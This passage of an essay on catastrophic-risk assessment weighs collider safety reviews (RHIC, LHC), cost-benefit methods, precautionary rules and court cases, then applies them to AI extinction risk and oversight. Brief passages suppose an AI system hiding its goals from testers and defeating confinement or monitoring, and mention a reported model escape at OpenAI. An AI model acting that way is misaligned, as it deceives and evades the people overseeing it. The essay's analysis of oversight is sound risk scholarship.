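Suppose advanced AI adds 1% to world output, or roughly $1.1 trillion a year. The benefit exceeds the expected cost everywhere in the first column and nowhere in the second. The two groups' risk estimates differ by a factor of eight, but under either estimate the result depends on the value assigned to a life. Posner's own practice supports using the second column, because he reserved the $50,000 figure for risks below one in a million and used $2 million for a more likely asteroid strike. The table compares having advanced AI with not having it at all, but people seldom face that choice. A developer deciding whether to delay one system needs to know how much the delay would reduce the risk.

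### Working backwards from spending

When he had no good estimate of a probability, Posner sometimes turned the calculation round:

implied probability = yearly spending on prevention ÷ loss if the disaster happens

Society is spending too little if the implied probability is far below the best estimate of the real one. Posner's clearest example was an asteroid large enough to kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million a life, the loss would be $3 quadrillion. The world was spending about $3.9 million a year on the danger, which implied a probability of 1 in 770 million. A British task force had estimated the real probability at 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher, so even large errors in the inputs would not close the gap.

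This works for asteroids because astronomers can count them and study old craters. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff considers Posner's argument weakest when it comes to other dangers. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), he asks how we can know that we are doing too little about some risks and too much about others if we do not know how big they are. He still thinks economics can help people frame such choices, as long as it informs the decision and does not dictate it.

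Posner said that nobody was spending anything to reduce the strangelet risk at RHIC, which implies a probability of zero. Parson replies that the safety reviews should count as spending, and that spending of $1 million a year would imply a probability of 1 in 600 million. That looks far too low compared with Posner's assumed 1 in 10 million, but about right compared with the supernova bound of 1 in 500 million. The method gives no way to choose between these comparisons.

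It also compares total spending with the total expected loss, when the useful question is what the next dollar would achieve. Let E be yearly spending, L the loss and P the probability that remains after the spending. The best choice of E makes E + P × L as small as possible. If P falls by a% whenever spending rises by 1%, the minimum is at

E = a × P × L

Posner's rule is therefore exactly right only when a is 1. If P × L is $60 million and a is 0.1, the right amount to spend is $6 million. If no precaution has any effect, the right amount is zero. Parson adds that the only obvious way to reduce the strangelet risk was to restrict the research, so a larger safety budget might have reduced the risk very little.

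It is also hard to decide what to count as prevention. Posner applied the method to bioterrorism and counted the $2 billion a year that America spent on biodefence. Reason objects that intelligence work, medical research and better communications also protect people from an attack. It guesses that including these would raise the implied probability from 1 in 500,000 to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

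AI has the same problem, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. There is no agreed total for spending on preventing extinction by AI. If the total were $10 billion a year and the loss $33 quadrillion, the implied probability would be 1 in 3.3 million, about 160 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate. This difference suggests spending more only if the forecast is reliable.

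It is more useful to compare extra spending with the reduction in risk it achieves. If only people alive today count, and each life is valued at $2 million, an extra $10 billion a year is worth spending when it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1.6 million. That is little more than 1% of the superforecasters' estimate of the risk. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies more government action, without giving special weight to the distant future, and this calculation supports that argument. However, we lack evidence of how much any particular programme would reduce the risk.

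Passing such a test is not enough either, because a country might be unable to afford every precaution that passes on its own. The American Economic Association reports research suggesting that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together. Preventing one is worth less if another is likely to kill the same people soon afterwards.

### How small is small enough?

Kent measured the risk in expected deaths, without putting a price on life. He multiplied the published risk bounds for RHIC by the world population of about 6 billion. Dar and colleagues' main bound, 1 in 50 million over ten years, allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest lunar bound, 1 in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000.

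He then asked how many people RHIC could be certain to kill, for example through a radiation leak, and still be allowed to run. He guessed that most people would say fewer than about ten, and thought it clear that no government would accept 120. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. A bound that allows for 120 expected deaths is therefore not enough on its own. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind that bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent was asking whether the bound alone should reassure anyone, so it makes sense to consider the worst case it allows, though de Rújula is right that 120 deaths was never a prediction.

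Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which he summarises as forbidding a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. At that limit, the expected toll is five-millionths of a death a year. Dividing this by 6 billion people gives roughly 10^−15, so a consistent policy would keep the yearly chance of extinction well below that. If the Earth could support about 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, for another billion years, extinction would also prevent 10^17 future lives. Counting these lives equally with present ones lowers the limit to 10^−22.

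Arthur Compton apparently accepted a far higher risk during the war. In a 1959 interview, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe later told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had invented the figure "off the top of his head". Even so, the risk people will accept seems to depend on the purpose, since Compton was weighing the chance of catastrophe against losing a world war.

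Some physicists and officials proposed judging RHIC by an "asteroid test" instead. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, which Kent puts at roughly one in a billion a year. He objects that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year on the grounds that many more die naturally. The asteroid risk is also partly avoidable. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

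A better objection is that a limit of 10^−15 might forbid almost everything. Kent answers that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have lowered the bounds for RHIC considerably. He also accepts that the benefits of research might justify a risk above his limit, if the research's supporters say so openly and do not call the risk negligible.

For AI, the superforecasters' estimate is about 50 billion times the limit. It implies 400,000 expected deaths a year, and the experts' estimate implies about 3 million. A risk this large is not negligible, so supporters of AI would have to argue that it will save a similar number of lives, perhaps through new medicines, and that safer or slower development could not bring the same benefits.

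### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Since the argument must be either sound or unsound, the full probability is the sum of two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 10^−12 a year for accelerators makes a good example, if we treat it as an estimate. Suppose that their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that disaster would then have a yearly chance of one in a million. The sum is

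(10^−12 × 0.999) + (10^−6 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−12 + 10^−9 ≈ 10^−9

Allowing for the possibility of error makes the estimated risk about a thousand times larger. Lowering the original figure from 10^−12 to 10^−15 would make almost no difference.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Dar and colleagues' strangelet bound takes around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. The error may be in the theory, in the model that applies it (as at Castle Bravo) or in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Parson notes that the probability of abrupt climate change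 implied in Posner's book, 1 in 388,000, should be about 1 in 39,000.

However, a flawed argument does not make disaster likely, because its conclusion can still be true. If Tegmark and Bostrom's model of planet formation were wrong, physicists would still have separate reasons for thinking that strangelets are positively charged and almost impossible to make. Those reasons might keep the chance of disaster at 10^−10. The second part of the sum would then be only 10^−13, and the total would hardly change. In this example, the possibility of error accounts for most of the total only if the chance of disaster given an unsound argument is above about 10^−9.

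Ord and colleagues were less willing to assume such small values when they examined the LHC. They calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

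They were right to ask for that further argument, but 0.15% is not a demanding figure. It would mean that a physicist who found a mistake in the report should give the LHC a 1 in 700 chance of destroying the Earth. The one serious flaw they identify in the RHIC case, the observer selection effect, did not lead anyone to conclude that the risk was that high.

Independent arguments, such as those of Giddings and Mangano about black holes, make error less likely because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. Arguments that depend on the same theory give less protection.

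An AI developer might likewise argue that its new model had only a one in a million chance of causing extinction, because it had behaved well in tests. Suppose this argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that the chance of extinction would then be 1 in 1,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. These inputs are invented, but there is reason to expect the chance that the argument is unsound to matter more for AI than for a collider. The argument from good behaviour fails if the system is hiding its goals from its testers, and such a system is more likely to be dangerous, whereas a mistake in a model of planet formation has no connection with whether strangelets are dangerous. Confinement and monitoring would still offer some protection, unless the system could defeat them too.

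The formula can also reduce a high estimate. An argument might put the chance of extinction by AI at 50% but have an 80% chance of being unsound. If the chance of extinction is 1% when the argument is unsound, the total chance is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.01 × 0.8), or about 11%.

### Precautionary rules

People who distrust all these numbers often turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for restraint when an activity might cause grave harm, even if the evidence is incomplete. The strictest versions forbid any activity until its supporters prove it safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule forbids everything, including doing nothing, because inaction has dangers too. For example, if a new drug is banned, patients it would have saved may die.

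Posner proposed what he called a modest version of the principle, which Parson describes as a bias in how to estimate costs and benefits. People in rich countries gain little happiness from becoming richer still, so extra wealth will rarely justify a greater risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but Posner never specified how large the bias should be, and Parson considers his version barely less vague than the principle it was meant to replace. Posner's version counts against RHIC if the main benefit is eventual new products, but it does not help in deciding how much knowledge is worth for its own sake. For AI, it would give little weight to more entertainment and much more to a cure for a fatal disease.

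Sunstein developed a more definite rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). If regulators can estimate probabilities, they should take the full expected harm of a catastrophe seriously, even if it is very unlikely, and may pay something extra as insurance. When the probabilities are unknown, it may be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. In either case, regulators must also consider the cost of the precaution and any new dangers it creates.

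Maximin is simple but extreme, because it considers only the worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it makes sense only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and find the worst case unacceptable. The worst case must also be a realistic possibility.

RHIC meets most of these conditions. The public would have lost little if it had closed, and the destruction of the Earth is unacceptable. The dispute is over whether it could realistically have produced a dangerous strangelet, and physicists had good theoretical reasons for saying that it could not.

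Extinction by AI is harder to dismiss as unrealistic because experts and skilled forecasters give it a chance well above zero, but the potential gains from AI are also much larger. Maximin may not favour a pause, because if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, the worst case could still be extinction. An agreement that made every developer pause would avoid this problem, so how maximin applies depends partly on whether such an agreement is possible.

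### When tiny probabilities dominate

When a method multiplies a probability by a loss, a large enough loss can make even an absurdly small probability outweigh everything else. The extreme case is the ruin argument of Taleb and colleagues, which treats total ruin as infinitely bad. But banning engineered crops might also have a tiny chance of leading to ruin, perhaps through famine and war. Both expected losses would then be infinite, so we can't use the argument to decide whether growing the crops or banning them is worse.

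The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result in 2009 without first assuming an infinite loss. If each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely, each step up adds the same amount to the expected loss. If there is also no largest loss, the total is infinite. Weitzman called his mathematical version the "dismal theorem". It implies that society might pay almost any price to avoid a remote chance of catastrophe.

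Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* describes a reply from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that on Weitzman's assumptions the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. The world was actually spending perhaps $4 million a year, but that proves little, because Posner's complaint was that people neglect such dangers. The $10 trillion figure is a better objection, because it implies a loss worth 10^24 dollars, or roughly ten billion years of the world's present output.

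One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This fails if people apply it to each decision separately, because small risks accumulate. As Issues in Science and Technology notes, only about 1 car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about 1 American in 100 dies in traffic. A physicist who ignored every risk below one in a billion could approve a million experiments with risks just under that threshold and create a total risk of almost 1 in 1,000.

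Another remedy is to limit how bad any outcome can be. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this has a drawback too. Most people would exchange a guaranteed benefit like extra years of happy life for a 99% chance of one ten times as large. If the offer is repeated, each time multiplying the prize by ten and the chance by 0.99, the chance of receiving anything after 1,000 exchanges is about 1 in 23,000. Someone who accepts every offer gives up a sure good for a remote chance of an enormous one, while someone who stops at some point refuses a vastly greater prize because of a very slight increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. No theory avoids all three of these results, so the strange conclusions that expected cost leads to in extreme cases are not a decisive reason to abandon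 it.

In practice, many far-fetched dangers of acting are roughly balanced by equally far-fetched dangers of not acting. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities give no reason to act either way. A collider is a less clear case because physicists have described how a strangelet could consume the Earth, but the research might also lead to a discovery that one day prevents an extinction. Kent accepts that even a very small chance of such a benefit could offset a risk as low as 10^−15. When the chances are that small, the evidence is not good enough to show which is larger.

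The objection has much less force against concern about AI. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, is higher than many risks that people insure against. It is too large to ignore on principle, so someone who rejects it needs to show that it is too high. The problem returns for individual decisions, because a single researcher or safety test may change the chance of extinction by less than one in a billion. But even a reduction of one in a billion would save about eight lives in expectation among people alive today, so a modest precaution can be worthwhile without appealing to infinite losses or distant generations.

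## Who decides whether an experiment is safe enough

The fifth premise of the accident argument is that those in charge may fail to foresee or stop a disaster. One reason is that the people who assess a danger often want the project to go ahead. A laboratory or company usually picks its own assessors, since most of the people who understand the work are its staff or partners. The assessors may still be right, but outsiders have to trust their judgment.

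### The Bevalac and RHIC panels

In November 1977 Bernard Harvey, an associate director at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, learned that physicists at a conference had asked whether Lee-Wick matter could grow. He thought the question deserved serious attention and recruited a committee. Kapusta lists seven members, including Harvey and three others from the laboratory or the university at Berkeley. They met behind closed doors and agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not make such matter. They saw no need for special precautions.

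The committee was better balanced than this suggests. Besides Lee, it included Alfred Goldhaber of Stony Brook, who had brought the worry to Berkeley. It also met before the laboratory upgraded the machine to handle uranium. Its main failing was secrecy. Its one-page paper contains no calculations and never circulated widely, so other physicists could not check the reasoning.

Brookhaven handled RHIC more openly. Its director appointed four physicists, who published their full argument so others could criticize it. But the laboratory still chose its own reviewers, and it did so in 1999, when the machine was complete. If they had found a serious danger, Brookhaven might have had to abandon the machine.

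### Did the assessors have a stake?

Posner objected that the panel's members had strong reasons to want the experiments to run. According to *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, Posner searched the web to confirm that they had gone on to do research at RHIC. Johnson counts three of the four as experimentalists who planned to work there. Kapusta counts two, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, and notes that Posner also classed Frank Wilczek, a theorist, as an experimentalist. The number matters little, since theorists wanted the data too. Sandweiss had led Brookhaven's earlier search for strangelets, which made him unusually well qualified but also meant he was not neutral.

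Kapusta defends the panel. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never belonged to the same collaboration, and its two theorists had never written a paper together. He adds that physicists enjoy challenging one another's ideas and calculations.

They did find weaknesses in this case, such as the gap that Dar and colleagues noticed in the lunar argument. Adrian Kent found a more embarrassing problem. In the first version of its report, the panel said that an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel revised its figures, withdrew its opinion on what risk was acceptable, and thanked him.

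This supports Kapusta's point about errors, but it also supports Posner. The remark about a comfortable margin was a judgment about how much danger everyone else should accept, and physicists have no special authority on that. Rivalry between physicists gives them a reason to correct each other's calculations, but much less reason to argue that the whole field should wait. According to Johnson, a physicist who voices private doubts becomes a laughing stock if the machine proves harmless. If he stops it, colleagues blame him for ruining a great experiment, and he can never prove he was right.

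CERN was no more independent when it assessed the LHC. It described its 2003 report as the work of "independent scientists", although one of them worked at CERN. Johnson describes the 2008 panel as five CERN employees, who relied on work by another employee and a physicist due to visit the laboratory. He writes that the scandal would be enormous if a drug company approved its own product this way. The comparison is fair about how CERN chose its assessors but less fair about the evidence, because a drug company can hide trial results, whereas CERN published its calculations, which any trained physicist could check.

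### Opposing teams and a science court

In 2000 the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero suggested using two teams. A blue team would try to assess the danger objectively, while a red team would make a genuine effort to prove that the experiment was dangerous. The main advantage is that red team members would gain credit for finding a flaw instead of risking their reputations. Kent also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate well before the experiment was due to start, and he wanted society to agree beforehand on an acceptable level of risk. A limit fixed in advance would have kept the RHIC panel from deciding after the calculation that 1 in 5,000 was good enough.

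Recruiting the red team would be difficult. CERN has boasted that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and many of the rest hope to. In his article criticizing the RHIC assessment, Calogero thanked several colleagues without naming them, because he did not want to link them publicly with such doubts. Astronomers, retired physicists and specialists in gravity could fill some of the places. A good red team would nearly always find some loophole, so somebody would still have to decide whether it mattered.

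A science court could decide whether an experiment is safe enough. Posner considered one among his reforms, but the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the best-known design in 1967. Scientists would argue each side of a technical dispute before judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would publish their findings on the facts and leave policy to elected politicians. In 1976 a White House advisory group recommended testing the idea, but the test never took place.

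Such a court would suit questions of fact, such as whether a strangelet would survive hitting the Moon. It would be less useful for deciding whether a bound of 1 in 5,000 is low enough. Kapusta also warns that a side in a legal contest loses if it cannot defend itself persuasively, even if it is right. The court could therefore block a safe experiment because physicists explained it badly, or approve a dangerous one because the laboratory argued well.

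### Posner's federal board

Posner proposed that Congress consider a law requiring a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board to review all research projects in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project that it found to create "an undue risk to human survival".

This would take the final decision away from the laboratory, but the laboratory would still have more expertise. A board covering several fields would need specialists in each, and would have to recruit them from the same small communities as the laboratory's scientists or rely on those communities for advice. Posner also wanted law schools to train more lawyers who were comfortable with science. Kapusta likes the idea but observes that the few law students with scientific training nearly always go into patent law or related fields, where the pay is better.

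Reviews would also take time, and a long delay would be expensive even if the machine ran later. A ban could do more harm, because the lost knowledge might include evidence about safety. RHIC's measurements later strengthened the case that the LHC would not make strangelets. A board that closed RHIC would have prevented those measurements and never learned whether its decision was a mistake.

The most serious objection is that a government could use such a board to suppress research it disliked, or a large company could use it to delay a rival. Posner's wording offers some protection by limiting the board to named fields and to threats to human survival. But "undue" is open to very different interpretations, since Kent's limit and the one attributed to Arthur Compton differ by a factor of three billion. Congress would have to set a standard, require the board to publish its reasons and let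 researchers appeal.

Even a perfect American board could not have stopped the LHC, because the collider is on the Swiss-French border and belongs to an organization of European states. Opponents of the collider had the same problem when they went to court.

### The collider lawsuits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, whose letter had helped to start the alarm about RHIC, and Luis Sancho sued the American government and CERN in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. They wanted to halt the LHC until the government had studied its effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies only to "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor found that the United States had paid $531 million of the LHC's $5.84 billion cost, or about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. She held that this was too little money and control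 for the law to apply, and dismissed the case without ruling on the danger. She agreed that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but said it belonged in politics.

Wagner appealed and lost. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give him the right to sue. They added that winning would have achieved nothing, because the American government did not control CERN and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. Even a ruling that the environmental law applied would have required only a study and a pause. An electrical fault in September 2008, not a court order, delayed the LHC's first collisions by more than a year.

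The German judges came closer to the central question. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked her government to use its influence there to limit the LHC to energies that older machines had already reached. She argued that the limit should stay until experiments had disproved the danger. The lower courts refused, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint in February 2010 (BVerfG 2010).

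The judges nevertheless held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the government has to act. If a research project might cause apocalyptic harm, the government must be able to regard that outcome as practically excluded, given the current state of science. But citizens have to accept the uncertainty that remains at the limits of human knowledge, because otherwise large experiments would be impossible.

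The judges also required a warning to meet a minimum standard. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes them as saying the woman was "unable to give a coherent account" of how her fears would come true. It was not enough for her to express a general distrust of the laws of physics or to demand that the government refute her. Some of her supporting ideas had never appeared in a scientific publication or been worked out even in outline. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse these gaps, because if it did, anyone could stop any project by inventing a terrible enough story about it.

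This is a sensible rule for sorting warnings, and American courts offered nothing as clear. Its weakness is that the BVerfG left the scientific assessment to the government and asked only whether the government had done it responsibly. The government could rely on accepted science, and much of the published work on the LHC's safety came from CERN. In a related case, Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a German statement that explicitly cites CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports as the basis for finding no danger. The woman could therefore take her case to several independent judges without any of them getting an independent opinion on the physics.

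### Judging the scientists instead of the physics

Johnson thinks that judges could do more. He cites a Kentucky dispute from the Second World War, in which a railway tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. The railway feared landslides onto its track, and the expert witnesses split evenly. The trial judge refused to stop the company, partly because a landslide would kill people only through an unlikely coincidence of time and place, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 1946. Johnson takes the case as a precedent for stopping a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt.

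A judge cannot settle a dispute about black holes by redoing the mathematics. Johnson suggests asking four questions about the people and the process behind a safety claim:

1. **Could the theory be wrong?** A new theory, or one that physicists are still revising, deserves less trust than one that has lasted.
2. **Could the scientists have made a mistake?** The judge can look at how many assumptions an argument needs and where its data came from. CERN's 2008 case against dangerous black holes used eight white dwarf stars, and for five of them the only cited source was a single paper from 2007.
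3. **Could they be fooling themselves?** Close-knit groups can talk themselves out of doubts, especially when their leaders want a particular answer and a deadline is near.
4. **Do they stand to gain?** This covers jobs, funding and reputations.

Unlike a journalist or a rival physicist, a court can demand internal documents and question people under oath. It could find out, for instance, whether anyone at a laboratory had kept quiet about a doubt. Some of Johnson's own evidence is thin. He mentions a talk at CERN in which the physicist John Ellis asked whether anyone thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a hint that dissent was unwelcome, but it may only have been a joke.

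The four questions help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, but they reveal little about how dangerous the machine is, since a biased panel can be right. All large projects have committed insiders, so a judge who relied on these questions alone could find grounds to stop nearly every project. Johnson thought that CERN did badly on the questions but that disaster was still very unlikely. His method therefore supports ordering an independent review more than it supports banning an experiment. It also needs something like the German rule, so that critics have to explain their fears before a court investigates the scientists.

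Johnson points out that a judge's task would be much easier if a public agency had set binding safety standards for accelerators, because the judge would only have to enforce them. No such agency existed, so the plaintiffs had to rely on an environmental law and a constitutional right to life.

### Who can stop an AI project?

AI companies are in much the same position as Brookhaven was in 1999. Each writes its own safety framework, which sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Its own executives then decide whether to continue. They sometimes halt work, as OpenAI did when it suspended training in September 2026. Outside testers such as Apollo Research do part of a red team's work, but the company decides how much they see and what to do about their findings.

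Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have an agreed standard to apply.

State laws add some legal force. The Paypers, a news site, reported in November 2026 that California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. California also protects whistleblowers, which should help an employee like Johnson's doubting physicist. From January 2027, New York will require published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large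 enough to be covered. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, beginning in 2028.

| Arrangement | Who judges the danger | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC in 1999 | Physicists chosen by the laboratory | The laboratory and the government that funded it |
| Company safety framework | The company | The company |
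| White House accord | The company and auditors it hires | The company |
| California and New York laws | The company, which must publish its framework | The company, though the state can penalize violations |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The company and an independent auditor | The company |
| Posner's board | The board | The board |

None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The laws make it easier for outsiders to learn about a danger, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. Posner's board would have required approval first.

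The reliability of an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Smoke is much easier to measure than the goals of an AI system, but the temptation to please a paying client is similar. Governments could use the same arrangement for AI audits without giving anyone the power to forbid research.

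A board like Posner's could review a collider's design once, before construction, but it would have to review an AI project repeatedly, because a model gains new abilities during training and the first approval might mean little a few months later. The board would also be too slow for an emergency like OpenAI's September escape, which was over within hours. The company would have to stop the run itself, but the board could require it to have a working off switch and could decide whether training should resume.
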